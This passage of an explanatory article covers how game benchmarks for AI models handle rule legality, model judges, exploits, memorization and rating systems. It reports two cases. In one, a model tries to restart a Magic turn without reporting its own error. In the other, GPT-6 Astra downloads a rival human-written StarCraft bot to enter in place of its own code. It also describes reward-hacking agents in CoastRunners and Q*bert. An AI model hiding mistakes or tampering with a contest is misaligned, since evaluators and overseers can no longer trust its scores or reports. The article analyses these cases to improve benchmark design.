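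The public LLM Chess leaderboard avoids the choice by reporting two numbers. Its June 2026 version plots a win rate that ignores these technical losses against "game duration", the average share of the maximum game length that a model gets through without breaking off. According to the leaderboard, most models in 2024 either broke the rules or played until the move limit, and stronger reasoning models largely overcame both problems in 2025.

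A list of legal moves doesn't help all models equally either. Kolasani and colleagues tested two reasoning models under several conditions, again for 30 games each against the random opponent.

| Condition | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| List available on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| List in every prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| No list | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and list in every prompt; the only action is to move | 71.7% | 96.7% |

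Grok 3 Mini evidently relied on the list. The o4-mini model scored higher without the list than when it had to ask for one. Much of its trouble therefore probably came from the dialogue with the harness, in which it had to choose between requesting the board, requesting the moves and making a move. A loss for "instruction-following" can have little to do with the rules of chess. With only 30 games per condition, differences of about ten points may be due to chance.

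BotzoneBench supplies the list in every prompt, and even the smallest model tested, Qwen3-7B, followed the rules. But it performed at the level of random play in five of the eight games, so its rule-following is almost no evidence of strategic skill. Li and colleagues had also dropped Go because models broke down, timed out or made invalid decisions late in the game. They dropped a version of Qwen3 as well, because its long reasoning regularly hit the time limit. These exclusions partly explain the absence of rule-breaking.

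Lou and colleagues tested what happens when a model gets a legality checker of its own. They used 145 text games, removed the hints about available moves from some of them, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a checker for each game:

1. The model writes one function that proposes a move and another that decides whether a move is legal.
2. A program plays the game with this code, and the engine reports which moves were illegal.
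3. The model revises the code from up to five failed moves at a time, until no illegal moves remain or time runs out. This took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.
4. In the actual games, the model chooses a move and the checker tests it. If the checker rejects the move, the model gets a warning and tries again.

The finished checkers let through no illegal moves in new test games. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checkers won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. It also won 64.8% of matches against Flash without checkers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no checker in these matches, so the result shows that giving one side a legality checker can outweigh a difference in model size, not that Flash is the better player. The checkers also learned which moves are legal from the game engine, so they would reproduce any mistakes in it.

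### Playing *Magic* without an engine

A benchmark can keep legality as part of the test by removing the rules engine and letting the agent run the game. MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (June 11, 2026) does this for *Magic: The Gathering*. Its developer argues that a model good enough to play *Magic* well shouldn't need a rules engine, and that an engine would improve the worst play but not the overall quality of play.

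The model gets tools only for deck actions, such as drawing the top card, putting a card on the bottom, and shuffling. It has to keep track of everything else, including its hand and the cards in play. Some card effects take several tool calls. To "scry", for example, a player looks at the top card and may move it to the bottom. The model has to take the card from the deck to see it, return it to the right place, and remember that it never entered the hand. Afterwards, GPT-5.5 at medium effort checks whether the turn was legal and scores it.

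| Model | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.6 | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.7 | |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.2 | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.1 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8 | 26.6 |

Long turns make high scores difficult. If a turn has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, only about 60% of its turns will be free of errors. A strict legality check would also favor cautious play, since an agent that does almost nothing in a turn has few chances to make a mistake.

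MTG Auto Deck links to three recorded failures. Claude Opus 4.8, at low effort, wrongly returned a card to the deck and then reported the mistake. GPT-5.5, also at low effort, failed to put back the cards it had removed through an effect called discover, and also reported the mistake. Claude Fable 5, at medium effort, made a mistake with a tool and tried to restart the turn without reporting it, but the later check caught the attempt.

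An engine would probably have blocked all three errors, so nobody would have seen how the models dealt with them. Restarting a turn can also help a player more than just correcting the mistake, because a player who has already seen the next cards can plan around them. The scoring has to account for this. If reported mistakes carry the same penalty as hidden ones that the checker finds, and the checker finds only 80% of hidden ones, the average penalty is lower for hiding a mistake than for reporting it. A designer can remove that advantage by making the penalty smaller for reported mistakes or much larger for hidden ones.

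This is a small test run by a single developer, and it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. GPT-5.4 nano scored eight points higher than the larger GPT-5.4 mini, which may be noise. If each score were a percentage of 100 turns, the margin of error for a score of 60 would be about ten points either way. The 55.6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is far too large to be noise, but it may be specific to these tools and prompts. A separate concern is that the judge is the same model, at the same effort, as the top scorer.

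### How far to trust a model as judge

MTG Bench's developer found in testing that models were much better at recognizing a legal turn than at carrying one out. This is plausible, because the player has to get every step right, while the judge has the whole record and needs to find only one error to reject the turn. But the finding doesn't show how many errors the judge misses, or whether it misses more for some models than for others.

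A judge that has the same error rates for every agent reduces the differences between their scores but keeps their order. Suppose it catches 70% of illegal turns and wrongly rejects 3% of legal ones. An agent with 95% legal turns will appear to have 93.7%, and one with 90% will appear to have 90.3%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.4.

The models' ranking can change if the judge is more lenient toward one of them. If two agents each play 90% of their turns legally, and the judge catches 90% of one agent's illegal turns but only half of the other's, they will score 91% and 95%. This could happen without any favoritism when a model judges its own play. A model that misunderstands a card while playing is likely to misunderstand it while judging, and will then approve the illegal turn. A four-point bias could account for most of GPT-5.5's 5.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5,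 but only a small part of its lead over Claude Opus 4.8.

Some games need a judge. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, players can attempt almost anything, and a human referee decides how hard each attempt is. No rule covers swinging across a courtyard on a ship's rope, so the referee sets a target number. The player rolls a twenty-sided die, adds a bonus, and succeeds if the total reaches the target. A player with a bonus of 3 succeeds 70% of the time against a target of 10 and 45% of the time against a target of 15.

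Software can take over part of the referee's job in such a game. A program can roll the dice, subtract damage and block a spell that the player has already used up, all more reliably than a language model. But it can't determine whether 10 or 15 was the fair target for a roll. A model judge can rate the target, but experienced referees might disagree about it too, so there may be no correct answer to compare the rating with. The judge is more useful for checking whether the referee followed the written guidance and set similar targets for similar actions.

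For written rules, a benchmark designer can measure the judge's accuracy before relying on it. People who know the game plant errors in a set of turns and check how many the judge finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. The set should include turns played by each model in the comparison, and the results should be reported separately for each, because an overall average would hide any leniency the judge shows toward its own mistakes. A second judge from another company can also check the turns, and people can examine those on which the two disagree.

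## Legal play that defeats the purpose of the test

An agent can obey every rule and still score well in a way the benchmark's designers didn't mean to reward, and even a perfect legality check won't detect this. Researchers call this an *exploit*. The word covers several different problems, and a fix for one may not work for another.

### Bugs, loopholes, dominant strategies and tampering

Suppose an agent starts to win almost every game with the Ferry card. There are four things to check for.

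| Problem | Definition | Example with Ferry | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine bug | The code departs from the rules | The engine fails to discard Ferry, so the agent plays the same card every turn | Repair the code and replay the affected games |
| Loophole | The rules permit something their author didn't intend | The rules give a point for each draw, so the agent recycles Ferry forever instead of finishing the game | Make a ruling or change the scoring |
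| Dominant strategy | The content is intentional, but so strong that it replaces the skill under test | Playing Ferry at every opportunity beats any careful plan | Ban or weaken the card |
| Tampering | The agent acts on the contest from outside the game | The agent opens the engine's files and reads the order of the deck | Disqualify the run and block the access |

A designer can tell them apart by asking three questions in order:

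1. Did the agent act only through the moves that the game offers? If not, it tampered.
2. Does the engine's result match the written rules, including any rulings? If not, the engine has a bug.
3. Did the designer mean this play to work? If not, it's a loophole. If so, and it makes the skill under test unnecessary, it's a dominant strategy. Otherwise the agent has simply played well.

The order of the questions matters because an agent that has looked through the deck to see what cards are coming may then make only legal moves, all of which the engine handles correctly. Someone who skipped the first question would mistake it for a brilliant player.

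None of the questions is about what the agent was trying to do. A score that depends on a bug is equally worthless whether the agent found the bug by accident or went looking for it.

The second question can be hard to answer. If the rulebook leaves a case open, as with Ferry and the five-card limit, the engine's result is a ruling and can't be a bug. Most video games have no rulebook detailed enough to check the code against, so telling a bug from a loophole means guessing what the programmers intended.

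By this standard, the first attack on KataGo, which won through strict scoring of dead stones, comes closest to a loophole, and playing the card that Epoch AI removed from EBR-bench was a dominant strategy.

### A boat race and an arcade game

In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned by trial and error to play *CoastRunners*, a boat racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent's reward was its points total. The boat circled, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and did not finish the race.

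The boat acted only within the game, and the game counted its points correctly, so this was a loophole in the researchers' choice of score. The game is about winning the race, and a person who circled like this would lose. The "designer" in the third question is therefore whoever chose the score, who may have had no part in making the game. Rewarding the agent for finishing the race would fix the problem without changing the game.

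In the arcade game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color. In 2018 Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents to play it with an evolution strategy, a method that makes random changes to a neural network and builds on the versions that score best. One agent found a bug in the game that gave it a very large number of points.

Researchers use old arcade games partly to compare new scores with published ones. Fixing a bug in one of these games makes scores harder to compare, because earlier agents played a slightly different version. Researchers can instead leave the bug in and state which scores depend on it.

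### The StarCraft contest

Models can also write a program to play a game for them, which creates other opportunities for exploits. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a test based on *StarCraft: Brood War*, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army in real time. Each model has an hour to write a bot in C++, and can read three simple demonstration bots and play practice games against stronger bots written by people. The best of these is Stardust, by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen.

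On October 2, 2026, bots written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 competed in a live StarCraft contest, along with Pluto, a bot written by a person. Astra's bot did poorly through the day. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that the model then downloaded another bot, Stardust, to use in place of its own. McPheeters, who runs the contest, announced that Astra's earlier code would be restored so that the entry would not be "contaminated", and let the model continue.

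The frustration mentioned in the headline is a guess, but observers reported a series of losses followed by a download, and that is enough to classify the case.

The model brought in a finished bot from outside, which is best described as tampering because it was supposed to compete by writing code. A defender could call this a loophole, because McPheeters' September description asks for a bot but doesn't explicitly ban downloaded code. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) takes the task to be building a bot, not importing one. That is surely the right reading, since the score would otherwise measure Nielsen's programming. The September benchmark set Stardust's own score at 100 and the weakest demonstration bot's at 0, so a model that entered an exact copy of Stardust would get about 100 without writing any strategy.

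Models play far below that level by honest means. In McPheeters' *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), published two weeks after the contest, GPT-6 Astra ranked first among the models but won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other top bots, or about 19 of 270. An exact copy of Stardust should win about half its games against the original, so a swap like this would be easy to spot in the results.

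A swap in a single run might be harder to notice in the published average. The new version scores each model by the average win rate of its five bots, and three models scored between 37 and 39. If four of one model's bots won 38% of their games and the fifth was a copy that won 90%, the model would score 48.4, about ten points above models of equal ability.

Restoring the earlier code was a mild response and may not have undone everything. If the model had read any of Stardust's code, it could have stayed in the model's working record after the files were gone. Nobody has shown that the download helped, but restarting the model with an empty record would have removed the doubt. According to Kotzer, McPheeters reported a few hours later that Astra could beat top-tier bots. Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that only Pluto was left to beat. But two days after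 the incident, McPheeters posted that Astra had failed to avoid a record of 0–1000. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes these messages but doesn't name the opponent.

The October version of the benchmark turns off web search and allows no other internet access, though McPheeters doesn't connect this with the incident. These restrictions block the route that Astra took, but a model could still reproduce a well-known bot from memory if the bot's code was in its training data.

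A simple rule of "no borrowed code" would not work either, because models in the October version start with a skeleton bot that only mines, the code of the demonstration bots and two standard programming libraries. A designer who allows this much reuse has to state the limits. A program can partly check a rule such as "You may reuse anything in this folder and nothing else" by comparing each entry with known bots.

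The same contest could also have a real loophole. A game normally ends when one side has lost all its buildings, but after 60 minutes the side with the higher score for kills and destroyed buildings wins. A bot could take an early lead, hide a building in a far corner and run out the clock. This tactic would be legal, and the engine would score it correctly. McPheeters took the time limit from an existing ladder for *StarCraft* bots, so regular competitors on that ladder might consider the tactic fair play.

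### Whether finding an exploit is part of playing well

There is a serious argument for counting exploits that stay inside the game, though few people would defend entering someone else's bot. The argument is that a game consists of whatever its rules and code allow, so a player who finds a route the designers missed has understood the game better than they did. On this view, the score is right and the designers' idea of good play was too narrow.

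Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, are the best example. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) argues that speedrunners come to understand a game's mechanics more completely than its developers do. Some studios consult them during development, and some have deliberately kept exploits in their games. Kicevski mentions an earlier game-playing model that used glitches to finish *Sonic the Hedgehog* faster, which is good play in a speedrun that allows glitches.

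An agent may need to discover an exploit only once to raise its score in every later game. Suppose agent A wins 40% of its games by ordinary play and agent B wins 60%. An agent that discovers a certain exploit at the start of a run wins every game in that run. A discovers it in one run in five, and B never does. Each agent's score is its average over five runs.

| Runs in which A finds the exploit | Probability | A's score | B's score |
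|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 41% | 52 | 60 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 64 or more | 60 |

Even if nothing else varies, A ranks first in about a quarter of evaluations. Playing more games within each run wouldn't help, because all the games in a run depend on the same discovery. More runs or more exploits to find would help. A set of 100 different games, each with its own hidden shortcut, would measure skill at finding shortcuts quite well.

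Finding an exploit also isn't always evidence of understanding. The evolution strategy that found the *Q\*bert* bug needed only random changes and a record of which ones scored well. An exploit that a language model uses may have been described in its training data. Fujinuma and colleagues included *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, because its routes and records are much less likely to be in training data.

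Whether an exploit should count depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the benchmark is meant to measure how fast an agent can finish a game by any means within it, the exploit should count, and removing it would spoil the test. An exploit that makes planning unnecessary should not count in a benchmark meant to measure planning, however clever it is. Scores become misleading when a designer claims to measure one thing but scores another, as with the boat in *CoastRunners*.

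### How speedrunners keep both kinds of record

Speedrunners keep separate records for different categories of run, so they don't have to settle this argument. Each category states what a player must achieve and which methods are allowed. The records that Fujinuma and colleagues use for comparison come from several categories.

| Game | Category | Record | What the category means |
|---|---|---|---|
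| *Pokémon Red/Blue* | Any%, glitchless | 1:43:40 | Finish the game, however little of it you complete, without glitches |
| *Super Mario Land* | Any% | 12:21.183 | Finish the game, however little of it you complete |
| *Mario Kart 64* | All cups, skips | 22:24.640 | Race every cup; skipping parts of a track is allowed |
| *SuperTux*, first level | Version 0.6.x | 26.98 seconds | Play on this version of the game |

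With separate categories, a new glitch may transform the category that allows glitches, but the glitchless record stands. This is useful because glitches can be discovered very late. According to Fujinuma and colleagues, a speedrunner found one in *Super Mario Bros.* 40 years after the game's release. Categories for game versions serve a similar purpose, since an update can add or remove a glitch.

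Speedrunners also separate live play from tool-assisted runs, in which someone prepares the button presses frame by frame. A tool-assisted run can show what is possible in a game, but it doesn't require a player's reflexes.

### SpeedrunBench

Fujinuma and colleagues' benchmark, SpeedrunBench, covers nine games: *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Land*, *SuperTux*, *Mario Kart 64*, *SuperTuxKart*, *Pokémon Blue/Red*, *Tuxemon*, *Civilization I* and the maze game *Astray*. Agents try to reach a goal, such as the end of a level, in as few frames as possible. In the online setting, an agent looks at the screen and chooses its next actions. In the two offline settings, it starts either from scratch or from a slow run that already reaches the goal, then edits a complete list of button presses and replays it, usually for 200 turns.

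Agents were much slower than human record runs in the long games. In online play, Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge in *Pokémon*, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, so even the fastest agent took about four times as long. Averaged across the games, the best model took more than twice as long as the human records.

Short levels went better, but the conditions made a big difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got these results on the first level of *SuperTux*:

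| Condition | Frames to the goal |
|---|---|
| Improve a 9,498-frame run, one attempt per turn | 9,428 |
| Start from scratch, one attempt per turn | 1,918 |
| Improve the same 9,498-frame run, testing up to 200 versions per turn | 1,847 |

The last result is within 7% of the human record. With only one attempt per turn, the model barely improved the slow run, although it could find a route almost five times faster when it started from scratch. Extra attempts overcame this problem. On *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after testing about 220,000 versions in roughly 114 hours. A benchmark that rewards discoveries therefore has to hold the number of attempts constant, or its scores will partly reflect how many attempts each model had.

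SpeedrunBench sets no general rule on glitches, and its human records come from different categories. This can distort comparisons in either direction. The *Mario Kart 64* record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track. No model used it, so the models look slower than they would against a record for driving the whole course. The *Pokémon* record is glitchless, so an agent that found a major glitch could beat it without being better at glitchless runs.

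An invented example shows how much one mismatch can affect an average. Suppose an agent takes 50% longer than the record in each of eight games. In the ninth, it drives a track in 110 seconds. The record for that track is 100 seconds without a shortcut and 30 seconds with one.

| Record used for the ninth game | Agent's time there | Average over nine games |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shortcut | 110% of the record | 146% |
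| With the shortcut | 367% of the record | 174% |

The offline results are also mismatched with the records, because the agents edit button presses frame by frame and the records come from people playing live. Tool-assisted runs would be a closer comparison. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol started from a 2003 tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.*, which others have since beaten, and cut three frames from its 18,834. Merging two other near-optimal runs saved 26 frames. These gains are small, but they improve on a run that someone had already optimized by the same method.

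The goal for *Civilization I* has a possible loophole. The score is the number of frames an agent takes to reach turn 10, and the quickest way to get there is presumably to do as little as possible each turn. An agent that did this would meet the benchmark's aim of measuring speed, but its score would be almost no evidence of skill at building a civilization.

### Whether benchmarks should have categories

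Separate categories would have helped with the older cases. *CoastRunners* could have one score for points and another for finishing the race, and *Q\*bert* could have one table for runs that used the bug and another for runs that didn't. Readers could then recognize an agent's remarkable discovery without mistaking the agent for a better player of the usual game.

Separate categories make testing more expensive, though. An agent that may use an exploit will play differently from one that may not, so each category needs its own games, and two categories roughly double the cost of testing. Testers also have to tell each agent which category it is in, just as they have to tell it about a ruling. Otherwise, an agent that avoids a glitch because it looks like cheating will lose to one that uses it.

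Speedrunners can watch a recording and argue about whether a trick is a glitch, but a benchmark that runs thousands of games also needs a definition that a program can apply. This is often easy for known exploits. A program can check whether a kart passed every section of the track, or whether a player collected the same points over and over. It can't look for an exploit that nobody has described, so people still have to examine the highest-scoring games before publishing the results.

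A benchmark can also define categories by the tools it allows. Fujinuma and colleagues ran *Astray* under two sets of conditions. In the first, agents could load the maze and simulate it on their own machines. In the second, the researchers withheld the game, its documentation and a browser. Simulating the maze is sensible under the first, but an agent that obtained the game files under the second would be tampering. A *StarCraft* contest could likewise have a class for bots that build on any public code, where entrants could legitimately start by downloading Stardust.

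For most benchmarks, a separate category for runs that use an exploit is worth the effort only if the exploit is known, a program can detect it, and it changes the ranking. Otherwise, it is simpler to fix the bug and mark the older scores. Comparing an agent with a human record from the same category takes much less work, since the designer only has to choose the right record. For example, if a *Mario Kart 64* agent drives the whole track, the designer should compare its time with the best human time for driving the whole track.

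## Why earlier game benchmarks misled or wore out

Even without exploits or mismatched records, a game score can be poor evidence. Some older benchmarks were so predictable that a program could score highly by memorization, and some famous matches left out much of the game. Other benchmarks used games described in the models' training data, ranked models only against one another, or became too easy. Designers have found remedies for these faults, but most of the remedies have drawbacks.

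### Memorized button presses in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers used it to test whether one learning method could master many different games, and hundreds of papers reported scores on it. But the console had no source of randomness, so almost every game started in the same state each time, and the same button presses always led to the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that a program could score well by memorizing one good sequence of presses and ignoring the screen.

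Some of these researchers had written a program, the Brute, that does exactly this:

1. It records every sequence of presses it has tried and the points each one earned.
2. In the next game, it repeats the best sequence so far, with an occasional random press.
3. If the random press leads to more points, the new sequence becomes the one to repeat.

The Brute needs to try a sequence of actions only once to learn its score, because the same sequence always produces the same result. In an earlier comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

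The remedy that Machado and colleagues propose is called *sticky actions*. On each frame, the environment ignores the player's choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. Suppose a player is moving left and switches to right:

1. On the first frame, the game receives "right" with a probability of 75%. Otherwise the character keeps moving left.
2. The same draw takes place on the next frame. The chance that the character is still moving left after two frames is 0.25<sup>2</sup>, or about 6%, and after three frames it is under 2%.
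3. Once "right" has gone through, repeating the previous action makes no difference, so the player has full control until the next change.

The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 1/180 of a second, which a person would hardly notice. But a memorized sequence with 20 changes of direction now has only a 0.75<sup>20</sup> = 0.3% chance of running exactly as planned. After the first slip, the remaining presses may come at the wrong moments, whereas a player that watches the screen can adjust.

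The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the picture on the screen.

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

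Under the original conditions, the Brute outscored DQN at *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, even though DQN could react to the game and the Brute couldn't. With sticky actions, the Brute no longer beat DQN at any game, while DQN's own scores changed by at most 11%.

Other fixes were weaker. Some researchers started each game from a random position, but the rest of the game remained predictable, so a program like the Brute still did well. Others replaced a few of the player's actions with random ones, which in *Q\*bert* can throw a careful player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can let go of the controls before reaching the edge and will probably stop in time.

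Sticky actions don't make older scores comparable, and many of those scores already weren't, because researchers used different methods. Some ended a training game when the player lost a life, while others waited until the game was over. Some reported a program's best performance at any point in training, which hides whether the program later got worse.

Shuffling the deck in a card game prevents this kind of memorization if the order changes between attempts. Li and colleagues explain that BotzoneBench uses the same 32 random seeds for every matchup so that all models get the same random draws. This is safe if a model starts each game with no memory of the last one. An agent that keeps notes between games could learn the order of the deck, so the benchmark's designer would have to use a new shuffle for every attempt.

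### Famous matches with part of the game left out

Even an unpredictable match can test only part of a game. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that had learned *Dota 2* by playing against itself, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. *Dota 2* is played by two teams of five, and each player controls a hero with special abilities. The match allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes then in the game and excluded several items that let a player control extra units.

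Heroes' abilities combine, so counting pairs of heroes shows how much was missing better than counting heroes does. There are 136 pairs among 17 heroes and 6,786 among 117, so the match covered about 2% of them. The champions had also developed their skills on the full game and had practised the reduced one much less. The result is strong evidence that the system could coordinate five heroes through a long game and beat excellent players at that version, but little evidence of how it would have coped with the other 100 heroes.

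The dispute over AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, was about speed and vision. An early version beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019. All the games used one map and one pairing of the game's three races. The program could see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while a person has to move the camera to see beyond one screen. It averaged fewer actions per minute than its opponents, but critics pointed to bursts of fast, precise control in battle that no person could match. A prototype that had to move the camera lost its only exhibition game, but it had trained for only a week, and one game is weak evidence that the wider view had made the difference.

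DeepMind addressed most of these objections in a later version. It used a camera view, took at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and played all three races on the public servers. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of players. This result is better evidence of strategic skill than the 5–0 wins because superhuman speed explains much less of it.

Designers still restrict games for good reasons. The *StarCraft* benchmark that McPheeters runs, for example, uses one race and three maps. This is fair to the models because they all write bots for the same reduced game, but a high score doesn't show that a bot could handle the other races.

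### Games that models have read about

The training data of a large model contains huge numbers of recorded chess games, many of which share the same openings. A model can therefore play its first ten moves well from memory, as Kimi K2 apparently did in Kaggle's chess tournament. Similarly, if a strategy guide for a card game names the strongest card, a model trained on it can skip the comparison that the test was supposed to require.

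This isn't cheating, because people study openings and guides too. But a score can't show how much of the good play was recall.

In 2024 Costarelli and colleagues chose obscure games for GameBench to limit this kind of recall. None of the models they tested matched people on its nine games, and in the worst case GPT-4 scored below random play. But the games in a benchmark become less obscure once it is public, because people discuss them and publish transcripts, and later models may train on that text.

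A generator can keep producing new games instead. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) describes arcade games in a short formal language, so researchers can add games and levels quickly. It shows models the screen as a grid of text characters. Models made persistent errors in spatial reasoning and basic planning.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, generate card games for two players, most of them elaborate relatives of poker:

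1. A program randomly chooses the deck, the hands, the phases of play and the conditions that trigger special events.
2. Each component comes with its own rule text, and the program joins these texts into a rulebook.
3. Random players try the game 2,000 times. The program rejects it if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided games or too many phases almost never occur.
4. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. The researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another.

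Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Each model received the rulebook and a list of legal actions, and each pair of models played every deal twice, switching seats because the rules can favor one player. In the published example, the deck has four clubs and four hearts, and each player gets three cards. Before the betting, Alice may look at one of Bob's cards if her hand is all clubs or all hearts, which happens in 14% of deals. Bob may look at one of Alice's cards if he has at least two clubs or three hearts, which happens in 57%.

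The ratings are in chips, and the difference between two ratings is the expected difference in chips after a game. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B last with −2.56, so Astra should finish about 3.3 chips ahead on average. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all within 0.1 of Astra, too close to rank.

The ranking was also similar on games outside the benchmark, correlating at 0.96 with results on ten new games from the generator and at 0.83 with results on ten generated games without betting. Memorized solutions can't explain these correlations, but general strategic knowledge, which the researchers meant to measure, can.

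Generated games can become too easy as well. The researchers calculated perfect play for 27 of the 50 games, and the five strongest models roughly broke even against it. Of the GPT-6 Astra decisions the researchers could score, 99.1% were as good as any alternative. Those games can no longer separate the top models. The generator can produce larger games, and the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide on the eight hardest games, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the higher stakes in those games.

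### Whether generated rules are intricate enough

The example's long rulebook describes three secret roles, two rounds of betting and several events that depend on the cards. It also covers cases that published rulebooks often miss, such as what happens when a player has to draw from an empty deck.

But GENSTRAT's eight cards have only ranks and suits, with no text that changes the rules, so they can't contradict the rulebook or each other as *Magic* cards do. The games are also short, because the generator rejects any game in which random players average more than ten moves each. A match of *Ark Nova* usually takes hundreds of decisions. GENSTRAT is therefore a good test of planning under unfamiliar rules, but it hardly tests whether a model can handle hundreds of interacting exceptions.

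Generated rulebooks have gaps too. Checks after the tournament found one engine bug that mattered and several faults in the rulebooks. Some rulebooks left out details that only the engine's code specified, such as whether a prize card was random, and twelve gave the wrong moment for deducting a hidden cost. When Shadarevian and colleagues reran games with corrected text and code, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. Both players in a match had faced the same faults, which limits the effect on a ranking, as in the Ferry example when two agents meet an edge case equally often.

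### Ratings that depend on the other players

Tournaments have another weakness, which new games don't fix: a model's rating depends on its opponents. Most tournaments use some form of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player *i* a strength γ<sub>*i*</sub> and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at γ<sub>*i*</sub> / (γ<sub>*i*</sub> + γ<sub>*j*</sub>). On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, a rating is *R* = 400 log<sub>10</sub> γ. The chance of winning is then

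P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>j</sub>* − *R<sub>i</sub>*)/400</sup>).

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 models this way across ten games in Kaggle's Game Arena. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361. The 63-point gap means Carbon should score about 59% against Argon, counting a draw as half a win. Against GPT-6 Luna, in last place with 78, it should score 88%. A rating of 424 means nothing by itself, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions the same.

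The formula also assumes that a single number describes a player's strength against every opponent. If that is wrong, adding a third model can reverse the ranking of two models that haven't changed. Suppose A wins 55 of 100 games against B. Then C joins and plays 100 games against each.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 50 | 105 |
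| B | 45 | – | 90 | 135 |
| C | 50 | 10 | – | 60 |

Model A leads model B by 35 points until model C joins. B then leads A by 74 points because it is very good at beating C, even though neither A nor B has become better or worse.

The effect may be small in a large and varied field. When Plomecka and colleagues expanded their field from 23 models to 39, none of the 15 original models they left unchanged moved by more than one place relative to the others. A combined rating can still hide large differences. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only four points apart in the first release, but Opus did better at most of the board games, while Sol won their poker matches 118–82.

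BotzoneBench avoids the problem by using opponents that never change. For each game, Li and colleagues arranged existing programs in levels, starting with random play at level 0. Programs at each level typically win 70–90% of their games against the level below. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decided games at its current level. At the level it can't pass, its progress is twice its win rate, so a model that wins 34% of its games against level 1 scores "level 1, 68%".

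This also reduces the work of adding a model. A full tournament of *N* models has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairings, so 39 models need 741, and a fortieth adds 39 more. On the ladder, a new model faces at most six levels, regardless of how many models have already been tested.

The measurements are limited by the programs available as opponents. In chess, the gaps between levels were too large. Four of the five leading models got stuck at level 1 without winning a game there, so the ladder couldn't rank them. In poker, Gemini 3 Pro beat the strongest program available, so its real level is unknown. Luck also affects whether a model meets the threshold, since a model with a true win rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of winning at least half of 100 games. Li and colleagues also warn against comparing levels between games, since level 3 may be much harder to reach in one game than in another.

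Plomecka and colleagues keep the tournament and try to reduce its cost. Their scheduler works on one game at a time:

1. It starts with a target for each pairing in each seating order, usually 20 matches.
2. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far.
3. For each pair, it calculates a confidence *q* that the model with the higher rating really is better. This depends on the gap between the two and on how uncertain the gap is.
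4. Up to *q* = 0.95, the target stays the same. Above that, the scheduler multiplies the target by 1 − *x*<sup>3</sup>, where *x* = 20(*q* − 0.95), and rounds down. A target of 20 becomes 15 at *q* = 0.98, 9 at *q* = 0.99 and 0 at *q* = 1.
5. It requests any matches still missing, then repeats the process as results come in. If the confidence drops, the target rises again.

The scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, or 61.7% fewer, and cut the bill from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. In two team games, it mistakenly counted each match as four results, which made its estimates too certain, but in the other eight games it still used 61.9% fewer matches. Pairs within 40 points of each other, which needed more matches, played almost 96% of their maximum, while pairs at least 500 points apart played less than 16%.

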